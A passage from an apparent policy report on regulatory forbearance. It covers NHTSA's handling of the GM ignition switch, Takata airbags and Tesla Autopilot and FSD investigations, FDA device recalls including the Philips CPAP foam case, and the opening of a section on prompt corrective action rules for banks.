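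In 2006 a Cobalt left the road in Wisconsin and hit trees, killing two young women. A state trooper who reconstructed the crash found that the ignition had been in the accessory position. He also found five complaints on NHTSA's public website about Cobalt ignitions turning off while the car was moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg. He concluded in February 2007 that the switch had probably kept the airbags from inflating. NHTSA's own crash investigators suggested the same explanation in a report they say they sent to the defects office that April. The defects office told the auditors that its staff had not reviewed the report.

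Two employees of the office read the trooper's report in 2007, but neither noted his finding. One, an airbag investigator, recorded the position of the switch but blamed the failure on the long delay between the car's first and last impacts.

In September 2007 a screener proposed an investigation of airbags that had failed to inflate in Cobalts and Ions. The proposal listed 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths, and did not mention the ignition switch. In November the panel decided not to investigate. Staff who attended later told the auditors that the panel thought the airbags had not inflated because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. The auditors concluded that the panel had misunderstood how the airbags worked. The airbag investigator also argued that complaints about these cars were no more frequent than complaints about similar models.

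NHTSA's associate administrator for enforcement, who was not at the meeting, thought the proposal "looks like one we want to jump on". The panel asked for someone to watch for further cases, and the screener who had written the proposal took the job. He left the agency in 2008 and nobody replaced him in that role.

The office continued to receive evidence about the Cobalt. In 2009 the head of the screeners asked for a special investigation of another Cobalt crash. Two employees read the results in February 2010 but did not report on them. One said that screening was not his job. The other did not remember the report, but said he would have looked only for engine and speed control problems. Later in 2010 a screener considered reviving the 2007 proposal but decided against it because the complaint rate was falling. In 2011 the office compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems, and the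 Cobalt ranked second for injuries and fourth for deaths. From 2012 GM sent most of its field reports in a newer word-processing format that the office's software could not read. Thirteen of them may have concerned the switch, and staff had read one by the time of the recall.

The office relied mainly on complaints from drivers, which were a poor guide to deaths. Between 2003 and the recall it received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models, and only 3 mentioned a death. Over the same years GM sent it about 2,000 death and injury reports on those models, about 90 of which involved at least one death. Not all of these deaths were related to the switch. Four of the eight specialised screeners said they were less likely to use the makers' reports because these arrived months late.

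GM bears much of the blame. In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, it admitted concealing the defect from NHTSA, beginning in 2012. The Inspector General did not examine what GM had withheld. Even so, by 2007 NHTSA had received enough information for a state trooper to identify the defect.

### What NHTSA knew about the switch

NHTSA never got beyond the lowest of the three grades of knowledge about the switch itself. Its files held evidence from September 2003, but nobody in the defects office accepted that the switch was defective until GM announced the recall. Officials there told the auditors that they had never discussed it. Knowledge of the airbag failures reached the second grade, since by November 2007 a screener and a senior official believed they were probably real and serious. Nobody tried to reach the third grade, legal proof, which would have taken an investigation. The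 agency's lawyers said the office could demand records from a maker before opening an investigation, but three of the screeners did not know this.

Whether declining the 2007 proposal was forbearance depends on the office's usual threshold for opening an investigation. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, argued in a letter to the Inspector General that the case was well above that threshold. By its count, NHTSA opened 39 airbag investigations between January 2000 and June 2014. Of these, 26 were opened on fewer than ten complaints, and only 3 involved a death when they opened. One began with a single complaint that a side airbag had cut someone's ear.

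The group campaigns against car makers, and its comparison has a weakness. Airbags are supposed to stay shut in many crashes, so 29 reports that they did so are weaker evidence of a defect than one report of an airbag that injured somebody by going off. But NHTSA had also opened an investigation of the Ford Taurus based on one fatal crash in which the airbag did not inflate. By that standard, a proposal with four deaths was strong, and declining it looks more like forbearance than priority-setting.

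The Center for Auto Safety also pointed out that NHTSA could have acted without understanding the airbags. In 1976 a federal judge held that a car that stalls on the road is a safety hazard, and manufacturers had carried out more than 300 recalls for stalling. In 2011 Chrysler and Volkswagen both recalled cars because the key could slip out of the "run" position. NHTSA staff spent dozens of hours trying to work out why the airbags had not deployed, although the same database contained stalling complaints that would have been much easier to prove.

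### Takata's airbags

Airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata had the opposite fault. Their inflators used ammonium nitrate, a propellant that deteriorates after years of heat and humidity, so an old inflator could explode and spray metal at the driver. Honda first recalled a small number of cars in 2008. NHTSA opened an inquiry the next year and closed it in 2010 without widening the recall.

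Honda admitted publicly in 2014 that it had left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports to NHTSA. The Inspector General describes the case without naming the company. Two NHTSA employees had noticed gaps in the reports and called Honda in late 2011 or early 2012 to ask about them, but the agency took no enforcement action until Honda admitted the omissions. The director of NHTSA's defects office told the auditors that manufacturers' reporting ran on an "honor system".

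By 2015 nobody disputed that Takata's airbag inflators were dangerous, but the recall covered tens of millions of cars and suppliers could not make enough replacements. In November 2015 NHTSA ordered carmakers to repair the riskiest cars first, starting with older cars in hot and humid places. The following June it told owners of certain Hondas and Acuras from 2001 to 2003 to stop driving them until they were repaired, because tests suggested that up to half of their inflators might rupture in a crash. The repairs were slow, but they followed a published order of priority and were not forbearance, although the years of inaction before them probably were. Ruptured inflators have killed more than two dozen people in the United States.

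### Autopilot and the 2023 recall

The same law covers driving software and ignition switches. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Tesla classes both as Level 2 systems, meaning that the software assists a driver who must watch the road and remains responsible. This complicates the idea of a defect, because if the software runs a red light and the driver does not brake, the maker can blame the driver.

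NHTSA reached roughly that conclusion after a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Florida in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. The agency closed the case without seeking a recall, though AgriNews (2023) reports that it criticised Tesla's marketing of the system. After more Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked on highways, NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, which AgriNews says focused on 322 crashes. This time the agency asked whether Tesla should have designed for inattentive drivers. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. The 1975 wheels ruling had left room for this argument, since it excused makers only from abuse they could not foresee.

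On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla with Autopilot in the United States. It had decided to do so on 5 December, five working days earlier, while stating that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. Tesla conceded in the filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update, which cars could download at home, that added warnings and checks on the driver. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars (98.8 percent) had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that need a visit to a dealer commonly leave a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired.

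However, installing an update may not fix the defect. NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day to determine whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily switch it off again. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in NHTSA's tests with the cabin camera covered, the update did not change how the warnings to the driver started. Tesla had also released further updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

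NHTSA had asked a similar question before, after Tesla changed Autopilot by remote update during the 2021 investigation without filing a recall. Teslarati's *NHTSA wants Tesla to explain why it improved Autopilot safety* describes the agency's request for an explanation. The law required Tesla to file a recall if the update repaired a safety-related defect, but not if it was only an improvement, even though the code would be the same in either case.

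### The crash-reporting order

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required makers to report serious crashes in which a driver-assistance or self-driving system was in use shortly before impact, so the agency has not had to wait for complaints about driving software. Reports under the order prompted the first FSD investigation and supplied much of the evidence for the second.

*Trump admin may kill rule on car crash reporting that hurts Tesla*, a news story apparently from late 2024, put Tesla's total at more than 1,500 reported crashes by mid-October of that year, against just over 100 for Honda, the next highest. Tesla also had 40 of the 45 fatal crashes. These totals are not crash rates, and they do not show that the software caused the crashes. Tesla had many cars using these systems, and its cars send it data automatically, so it learns of crashes that other makers may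 never hear about.

A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows the risk of reading too much into a single report. A Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA opened an investigation within days, one of nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

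In 2025 NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order. Makers now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They must report a crash involving driver assistance only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. A car needing a tow is no longer enough. The change spares makers and officials a lot of paperwork about minor collisions, but those can be the first sign of a pattern. Two of the six red-light crashes that NHTSA cited when it opened its second FSD investigation had no reported injuries. Crashes like those could now go unreported if no airbag went off.

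Much of the crash reporting to NHTSA is closed to the public. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged when people died. Tesla had blacked out the reasons in the public versions of its reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes another three deadly crashes from similarly redacted federal records. Because NHTSA has more information than the public, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the agency is tolerating a known flaw or has good grounds to think there is none.

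### Full Self-Driving

NHTSA opened its first defect investigation of FSD's driving on 17 October 2024. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, so FSD relies entirely on cameras, and NHTSA wanted to determine whether the software detects when glare, dust or fog obscures their view and warns the driver in time. The investigation covered 2.41 million cars and began with four crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023. Tesla reported that crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and started work on an improved detection system the next day.

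On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes. In those it had reviewed, FSD either never detected that its cameras were impaired or gave a warning only just before the impact. Tesla calculated that its new detection system might have made a difference in three of the nine. It also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had kept it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* reports that the wider analysis covers more than 3 million cars. At the usual pace, the analysis would finish by about September 2027, nearly four years after the fatal crash.

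The second investigation began on 7 October 2025 and concerns traffic law. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers 2,882,566 cars and lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In the most common kinds of report, FSD drove through red lights, sometimes after first stopping, or into lanes of oncoming traffic. The driver is supposed to catch such mistakes, so NHTSA is investigating whether FSD made them too suddenly, and with too little warning, for an attentive driver to step in. This test is a reasonable way to define a defect in a Level 2 system, but it requires evidence about drivers' reaction times as well as about the software.

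Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that investigators could reproduce the fault. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. This helped drivers in Joppa, but if Tesla changed only how its cars handle that intersection, it may have removed NHTSA's best test site and left the general fault in place. Tesla released a new version of FSD in the week the investigation became public (Carrier Management, 2025). In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a formal request for its records on the case.

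FSD now also drives some cars without anyone at the wheel. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones, with links to three videos as support. Anyone can file such a petition, and the law gives the agency 120 days to grant or deny it, which means by late January 2027 in this case. NHTSA can deny the petition as long as it gives its reasons.

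### Two investigations that ended without a recall

In 2026 NHTSA closed two other Tesla investigations after software updates. The first, opened in February 2022, covered 695,000 cars and concerned braking for no visible reason while cruise control or Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), dated 29 June, reports that drivers typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds. The agency and Tesla had received about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, or one for every 27 cars, but none involved a crash. Tesla had released two relevant updates, in February and March 2022. Complaints to the agency fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

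The decision looks sound. The failure was very common, but after four years without a crash the agency would have struggled to show that the risk was unreasonable. The evidence that the updates fixed the fault is weaker, because complaints had risen partly in response to publicity and may have fallen as the publicity faded. The investigation was also slow, with NHTSA sending Tesla its first request for data in May 2022 and its second in July 2024. The agency could not have been sure in 2022 that the braking wasn't causing crashes, and if it had been, the agency might have lost two years.

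The second case, which ran from January 2025 to April 2026, covered nearly 2.6 million cars and involved a feature that lets owners summon a parked car by phone. Investigators found about 100 minor crashes and no injuries, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon feature after software updates*. During the investigation Tesla sent out six updates that helped the system detect obstacles such as moving gates, and *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) reports that all the affected cars received them.

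| Subject | Opened | Cars | Main evidence | What NHTSA did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and inattentive drivers | August 2021 | 2.03 million | At least 13 fatal crashes | Obtained a recall in December 2023, then questioned it in April 2024 |
| Unexpected braking | February 2022 | 695,000 | 25,900 reports, no crashes | Closed it in June 2026 without a recall |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 2.41 million, later over 3 million | 9 crashes, one fatal | Began an engineering analysis in March 2026 |
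| Summoning a parked car | January 2025 | 2.6 million | About 100 minor crashes | Closed it in April 2026 without a recall |
| FSD and traffic law | October 2025 | 2.88 million | 58 reports, 14 crashes, 23 injuries | Requested Tesla's records in December 2025 |

In both closed cases, NHTSA said it had not concluded that the cars had no safety-related defect, and that it could act again. This standard wording leaves open whether the cars were legally defective. That does little harm when the part is metal, because the part stays the same and anyone can test it later. But the software that caused the braking complaints is no longer in most of the cars.

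### What a remote update changes

Recalling millions of cars to replace an ignition switch takes a part, a mechanic and an appointment for each car. Sending a software update costs the maker almost nothing, which removes one of the strongest reasons to delay a repair. The maker can also send an update when it only suspects a defect, long before anyone could prove one in court. Early updates benefit drivers, so a rule that discouraged them would be bad.

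Software updates make the flaw harder to measure. NHTSA can prove a defect by showing that it happens often, which means counting failures in cars that are alike. If the software changes every few weeks, only a few crashes happen under each version before the next replaces it. In the visibility case there were nine crashes, and Tesla's new detection system might have affected three of them. If it would have prevented all three, the same amount of driving would then produce about six crashes. But if crashes happen at random at a steady rate, a fleet whose software had not improved would also have six or fewer about one time in five. NHTSA would need several times as much driving to tell the two fleets apart, and Tesla would probably have replaced the software again by then.

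A falling count is therefore weak evidence that a fix worked when the numbers are small, though it is much better evidence in the braking case, where there were thousands of reports. A fix can also fail visibly. Waymo recalled its driverless taxis because they passed stopped school buses, and it finished updating all of them on 17 November 2025. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date, and in 2026 it opened an inquiry into the remedy. Missed repairs could not explain those later incidents, because every car had already been updated.

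Carmakers have a reason to prefer updates outside a recall. A recall makes public that a car had a safety-related defect, which helps people who are suing the company and may put off buyers. NHTSA can also be tempted by these updates, because it gets a repair without having to prove a defect or fight a lawsuit. But a recall requires the maker to describe the defect in public, notify owners and report each quarter how many cars it has repaired. If the maker falls short, NHTSA has a specific promise to hold it to, as it did with Autopilot.

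An update made outside a recall carries none of these duties. By April 2025 Tesla had publicly described a breakthrough in how its cameras handle glare. When NHTSA moved the visibility case to an engineering analysis eleven months later, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

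## Delayed medical device recalls: when patients depend on the flawed product

Drivers can often leave a car with a faulty part parked until it is repaired. Someone who needs a ventilator to breathe cannot switch it off for a month, and removing a faulty implant requires another operation. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, therefore has a reason that car regulators seldom have to leave flawed products in use. It is often a good reason, but it does not explain why patients were told so little about some of the flaws.

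### How the FDA learns of faults and what it can do

A maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA, but they normally report serious injuries only to the maker and need not report malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes edited versions of the reports in an online database called MAUDE. In GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit for Congress, FDA officials say they receive and review 2 to 4 million reports a year. That is at least 25 times the number of complaints NHTSA received from drivers in 2014.

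The same system handles faults in devices that use AI or machine learning. The FDA had authorised 950 of these devices by August 2024. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* notes that it is unclear how well the system captures their problems.

A maker that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting. The FDA then assigns the recall to one of three classes. In Class I, the most serious, there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. In Class II, the likely harm is temporary or reversible, or serious harm is a remote possibility. In Class III, harm is unlikely. Many recalls leave the device with the patient, sometimes with only new instructions.

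Since 1990 the FDA has also had the power to order a recall. Before doing so, it must find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, order the maker to stop distribution and warn users, and offer a hearing. It has ordered four recalls, for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution, and none since 1992.

### Eleven years of crumbling foam

A CPAP machine blows air through a mask to keep the airway open in people with sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops and starts during the night. After the Dutch company Philips took over the American maker Respironics, it began fitting the machines with polyurethane foam to muffle their noise. The type it chose breaks down in heat and humidity, so patients could inhale foam particles and the chemicals the foam gave off.

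ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, investigated the case with the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*. In June 2010 the manufacturer found foam particles in a machine that a customer had returned. By the end of 2014 it had received more than 500 complaints.

An FDA inspector later reviewed the company's files (FDA, 2021). They showed that staff learned in November 2015 that another Philips company had begun replacing ventilator parts because their foam was degrading. ProPublica reports that this was in Japan. In August 2016 a laboratory that had examined returned samples reported that this type of foam held up poorly in hot, humid conditions.

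In April 2018 the company opened an internal inquiry into the ventilators, and an engineer wrote to the foam supplier that the crumbling was "not a good situation for our users". The company closed the inquiry in June after rating harm to patients unlikely. It had counted 17 cases, although its later analysis found about 30 foam complaints for those ventilators from 2014 to 2017. It had also assumed that patients' airways would catch the particles, as healthy airways do. People on ventilators often don't have healthy airways, and some breathe through a hole in the windpipe.

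The company then told technicians to replace the foam parts when they serviced the ventilators. It did not report this correction to the FDA, and it took no similar action on the sleep machines. After the inspector discovered the omission, the FDA classified the 2018 correction as a Class I recall in March 2022, according to MedTech Dive.

Earlier in 2019, a DreamStation, one of the company's main sleep machines, had exceeded the limit for formaldehyde in a test. A formal investigation began that June. In December 2020 the company concluded in a risk assessment that the degraded foam posed a significant biological risk to patients. Philips told the FDA in April 2021 that it intended to act, and on 14 June it announced a recall of about 15 million machines worldwide. The inspector's findings are observations, not a final FDA ruling, but most of them are based on the company's own documents.

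### What Philips withheld and what the FDA had

ProPublica and the *Post-Gazette* counted more than 3,700 complaints that Philips withheld from the FDA over the 11 years. Philips said it had originally judged that it did not need to report them, and that it later handed them over as a precaution. The FDA could not have acted on the complaints until it received them.

According to FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024), the agency received 30 reports between 2011 and April 2021 that Philips identified as foam breakdown. Eight came from the United States, and none mentioned an injury. ProPublica found hundreds of other reports from Philips that described contamination, such as one from 2011 about a "black substance in the air path" of a ventilator. The FDA replied that such dirt could have come from outside the machines. It said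 that it reads every report but did not say when it had read these. In 2014, it had co-hosted a meeting that covered the danger that materials inside ventilators could contaminate the air.

This puts the FDA at the lowest grade of knowledge, with evidence in its files that nobody had put together. Thirty reports in ten years would have been hard to spot among millions. In early 2021 Philips searched MAUDE for reports of foam breakdown in its ventilators and found three, yet at least 14 of the 17 complaints it had reviewed in 2018 had matching reports. Philips may not have searched hard, but unlike the FDA's screeners, it knew what it was looking for.

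Before April 2021, the FDA mostly failed to detect the flaw, and Philips bears most of the blame for that. The stronger criticism of the FDA is that it tolerated late reporting. Since 2010, Philips and its sister companies had missed the deadline for reporting at least 60,000 complaints about their devices. In 2022, device makers as a whole filed more than 232,000 reports late, about one in eight. The FDA can seek fines, injunctions and criminal charges for late reporting, but it seldom does. Its warning letters to device makers, which cover all kinds of violation, fell from 217 in 2012 to 27 in 2022. The pandemic kept inspectors out of factories for part of that time, but inspections had already begun to fall in 2018.

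The FDA also told makers to replace the date on which they first learned of a problem whenever they updated a report. ProPublica and the *Post-Gazette* compared more than 100,000 reports with the originals and found changed dates in one in five. The FDA keeps the earlier versions, but anyone using the public database would think the maker learned of the problem later than it did.

### Five years of repairs

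The FDA issued its own public alert on 30 June 2021, about two months after Philips told it about the foam (FDA, 2024). In September Philips said it expected to finish the repairs and replacements in about 12 months. That autumn, FDA inspectors learned that the new silicone foam had failed a chemical-emissions test in a similar machine sold abroad, and the agency asked for independent tests. In March 2022, nine months into the recall, the FDA ordered Philips to notify all users because the company's efforts had been inadequate.

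Some of the repairs caused new faults. In November 2022 Philips reported that the new foam in some repaired ventilators could come loose and block the air inlet. The following April the FDA warned that some repaired sleep machines had wrong or duplicate serial numbers and might run on the wrong prescription or deliver no treatment. That month the FDA also corrected Philips's website figure of 2.46 million "new replacement devices and repair kits", which included kits sent to Philips's own repair shops.

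On 9 April 2024 a federal court approved a consent decree, a settlement the court can enforce. It requires Philips to carry out a repair plan agreed with the FDA and bars most American sales of new machines from the plants concerned until those plants meet the FDA's manufacturing rules. Philips Respironics (2026) reported in May 2026 that it was still repairing ventilators.

Much of this delay was unavoidable because there were too few machines. The FDA kept sleep machines on its shortage list from September 2021 to July 2023. The head of ResMed, Philips's main competitor, said that patients in some countries waited up to 12 weeks for one, according to Medical Design & Outsourcing. But in May 2022 the FDA had proposed ordering Philips to submit a plan for repairs, replacements or refunds. It never issued the order, and the decree that replaced it came 23 months after the proposal and nine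 months after the shortage had ended. An earlier order could not have produced more machines in 2022, but it would have given the FDA a plan to enforce once supplies recovered.

Nobody has established how many people the foam harmed. By September 2023 the FDA had received more than 116,000 reports linking it to injuries or faults, including 561 reports of deaths. Reports alone can't show what caused an illness, and most people would not have thought to blame the foam before the recall. Philips now concludes from its tests that the sleep machines are unlikely to cause appreciable harm. Emails obtained by ProPublica show that the FDA rejected an earlier version of this claim because the tests did not account for years of use. In 2023 the FDA asked for more testing. Philips says the extra tests have confirmed its findings for the sleep machines, while tests on the ventilators continue. ProPublica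 reported that the company has agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle patients' lawsuits without admitting fault.

If Philips is right, interrupting people's treatment may have done more harm than the foam did. That would weaken the case for a sudden recall in 2015, but it would not excuse the delay in testing, because without the tests neither Philips nor the FDA could know whether the machines were safe.

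### What the auditors found

The breathing-machine case led two senators to ask for the GAO audit, which appeared in December 2025. It covers 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The maker identified the problem in 3,788 of them and the FDA in 145. The FDA formally requested one recall and ordered none, so GAO counts them all as voluntary.

This does not prove that the FDA was lenient, since a company that expects an order has good reason to act first. But voluntary action can be slow. In 2023 an inspector found that a warming blanket for patients with hypothermia had overheated and burned people, and that the maker had not reported the burns. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the maker began a recall in December.

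The FDA's policy is to close a recall within three months of the maker finishing its work. It missed this target for 74 percent of recalls, a share GAO apparently calculated from the 1,408 recalls the FDA had closed. GAO counted a closure as late only after 90 working days, which is more than four months, so the share that missed the three-month target may be higher. In an earlier audit covering 2005 to 2009, 51 percent were late.

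Late closure is less worrying than the checks the FDA skips earlier in a recall. By the time closure is due, the maker says it has fixed or collected the devices, and a recall that stays open may put patients off a device that is now safe. FDA staff told GAO that they often do not read makers' progress reports or check in person that hospitals and suppliers have acted, because they concentrate on Class I cases and on the first stages of each recall. For many recalls, the agency therefore has little evidence beyond the maker's word that the remedy reached patients.

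The FDA had begun hiring three more people for recall work and had contracted for a fourth. A federal hiring freeze in early 2025 left the three posts unfilled, and the contract was cancelled. Officials told GAO that the agency's staffing plan for 2023 to 2027 was out of date, and they had not worked out how many people they now needed.

The FDA's legal powers are also limited. When a maker starts a recall, the agency can recommend changes to the plan but cannot impose them. In one case it wanted a press notice and the maker refused. In others it wanted makers to contact patients directly, but they thought telling doctors was enough. The FDA can issue its own warning, though conflicting messages may confuse people. It could also make the recall mandatory, but officials said this takes too much time and staff. FSLIC similarly had a legal power that it lacked the money to use.

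GAO recommended that the health department plan the FDA's staffing and assess whether the agency needs more power over manufacturers' recall plans. The department accepted the first recommendation and said it would consider the second. Both recommendations were still open in May 2026. FDA officials warned that new powers would help little without staff to use them.

### The reports the public could not see

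Until 2019 the FDA also kept many reports out of the public database. Its alternative summary reporting programme, which began in 1997, let makers ask to stop filing individual reports about a well-known problem and send quarterly summaries instead. The FDA granted 108 of these exemptions. Makers still had to report each death individually, but often did not have to do so for serious injuries.

The idea was reasonable for an agency with too many reports to read. Jeff Shuren, who then ran the FDA's device centre, defended it in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, arguing that staff could concentrate on new or poorly understood dangers. He added that the product's labelling often already described the known problems. But the labelling does not show how often a problem happens, and doctors relied on MAUDE for that.

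According to KFF Health News in March 2019, the FDA had received reports of at least 1.1 million incidents through the programme since 2016. The gap between the public and hidden databases was especially wide for surgical staplers, which close wounds inside the body and can cause serious bleeding if they misfire. *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* compares 84 public stapler reports with nearly 10,000 hidden ones. Surgeons can choose a different stapler for their next operation, so publishing these figures might have protected patients immediately.

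The day after the March story appeared, the FDA announced a safety review of staplers that would include seven years of the hidden reports, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Announces Sweeping Plan To Review Safety Of Surgical Staplers*. The agency may already have been preparing the review, but it had held the evidence for years. It knew of the flaw almost by definition, because a maker could get an exemption only for a problem the agency already understood.

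The FDA had started to wind down the programme in 2017, when it began requiring makers that still had exemptions to publish the number of events each quarter. Yet it accepted more than 190,000 injury reports under the programme in the first nine months of 2018, KFF Health News found. In June 2019 the FDA revoked the last 13 makers' exemptions and released the old data, more than 6 million reports by the count of ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists. Makers can still summarise some malfunctions each quarter, which keeps much of the reduction in paperwork, but the summaries are public and cannot include deaths or serious injuries.

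### Earlier warnings

The FDA used to announce many serious recalls only after classifying them, which took 32 working days on average for Class I recalls begun in 2024. In November 2024 the agency began a trial of "early alerts" for potentially high-risk recalls, starting with certain types of devices, including heart devices. In one case, it told the public three working days after the maker began its recall, about six weeks sooner than if it had waited the average time for classification.

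The FDA still has to learn of a problem before it can issue an early alert. In the Philips case, an alert might have eliminated most of the two-month delay between April and the end of June 2021, but none of the delay during the previous decade.

### When patients cannot do without the device

Dependence on a flawed device can justify leaving it in place. In a hypothetical example, surgeons have implanted the same heart device in 10,000 people when its maker discovers a flaw. For 8,000 of them, the flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm. The other 2,000 need the device for almost every heartbeat, and their risk is 6 percent. Surgery to replace the device seriously harms 3 percent of patients, so replacement would lower the risk only for the 2,000.

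| Policy | Harmed by the flaw | Harmed by surgery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every device in place and say nothing | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Replace every device | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Warn doctors, who replace only the 2,000 high-risk devices | 80 | 60 | 140 |

A regulator would be right not to order the removal of every device, since surgery would harm more people than the flaw. But if it also said nothing, 60 more people would come to harm than if it had warned doctors. Doctors know which patients are at high risk, and the regulator usually doesn't.

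A warning could also do harm by frightening low-risk patients into surgery, which would raise their risk from 1 percent to 3 percent. In this example, though, the warning would do more harm than silence only if more than 3,000 of the 8,000 low-risk patients had the operation. Explaining in the warning who should keep the device makes that less likely.

One warning may not be enough, because the risk can change. GAO cites research on a recalled pacemaker that began to fail more often after the recall started. Nobody told patients directly, and the researchers believed this led to worse outcomes. In the example above, if the low-risk group's chance of harm rose from 1 percent to more than 3 percent, they too would be better off with surgery, but they would know this only if someone told them.

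Breathing machines raise a different problem, because patients can stop using them without surgery. The FDA was concerned that some would face serious risks if they stopped treatment with no adequate alternative. It also told Philips that replacing machines on a first-come, first-served basis might not protect the patients in most danger. A warning can set off a rush for scarce replacements, much as Japanese officials feared that accurate figures would set off a bank run. That risk may justify delaying a warning for a few days while the regulator prepares advice and decides who should get the first machines, but it can't justify years of silence, because patients who could safely switch to another machine would have no reason to do so.

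Dependence is also a weak argument for continuing to sell a flawed device to new patients. Early in the pandemic, Philips launched a new ventilator containing the foam. With ventilators scarce, a flawed one may well have been better than none, but doctors could have made that choice knowingly. Under the 2024 decree, Philips can service and supply parts for machines already in use but can sell new ones only in limited cases. It must give up the profits on new devices it sells because patients need them, so it has less to gain from their dependence.

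Delaying a recall also makes more people dependent on the device. Philips launched the DreamStation in 2015, the year it learned of the ventilator repairs abroad, and kept selling machines with the same foam until 2021. If Philips had stopped in 2015, competitors might have been able to supply most patients. By 2021 they could not, and patients had to wait for repairs partly because Philips had sold so many more machines.

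## Laws that force regulators to act: prompt corrective action in banking

The FDA proposed in 2022 to order Philips to repair its machines, but no law set a deadline for its decision. American bank regulators have had such deadlines since Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act (FDICIA) in December 1991. The act uses triggers, which are measured conditions, fixed in advance, that require a regulator to take a specified action. If a bank's capital falls below certain levels, its regulator must restrict it, and if capital nearly runs out, the regulator generally must close the bank within 90 days.

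Congress was responding to thrift and bank failures that had cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996). Evidence about how examiners used their discretion also supported the idea of triggers. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) reviewed 72 banks that were struggling to meet the capital minimum. Regulators preferred to work informally with the bankers, and in about half the cases neither the bank's capital nor its underlying problems improved. In 37 cases, GAO's auditors thought the regulators should have acted more forcefully.

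GAO wanted a "tripwire system" tied to specific unsafe practices, so that regulators would act before losses reduced a bank's capital. Congress instead tied regulators' strictest duties to a bank's capital level. A companion section of the act covers management, pay and loan quality, but it provides only that a regulator "may" demand a plan from a bank that falls short. GAO later found that regulators made little use of that section.

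### The five categories

The act sorts banks into categories by several capital ratios. Two compare capital with assets weighted by risk, as the international rule for Japan's banks did. One of these counts total capital, and the other counts only Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with all assets, without weighting them by risk. A bank that falls short on any one ratio drops to a lower category. The table gives the levels that applied during the 2008 financial crisis, from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Regulators have since raised the Tier 1 levels and added another measure.

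| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | No dividend that would take it below this level |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital, and may not grow freely |
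| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Regulator must impose at least one further measure |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | – | – | Closure within 90 days, unless regulators justify something else |

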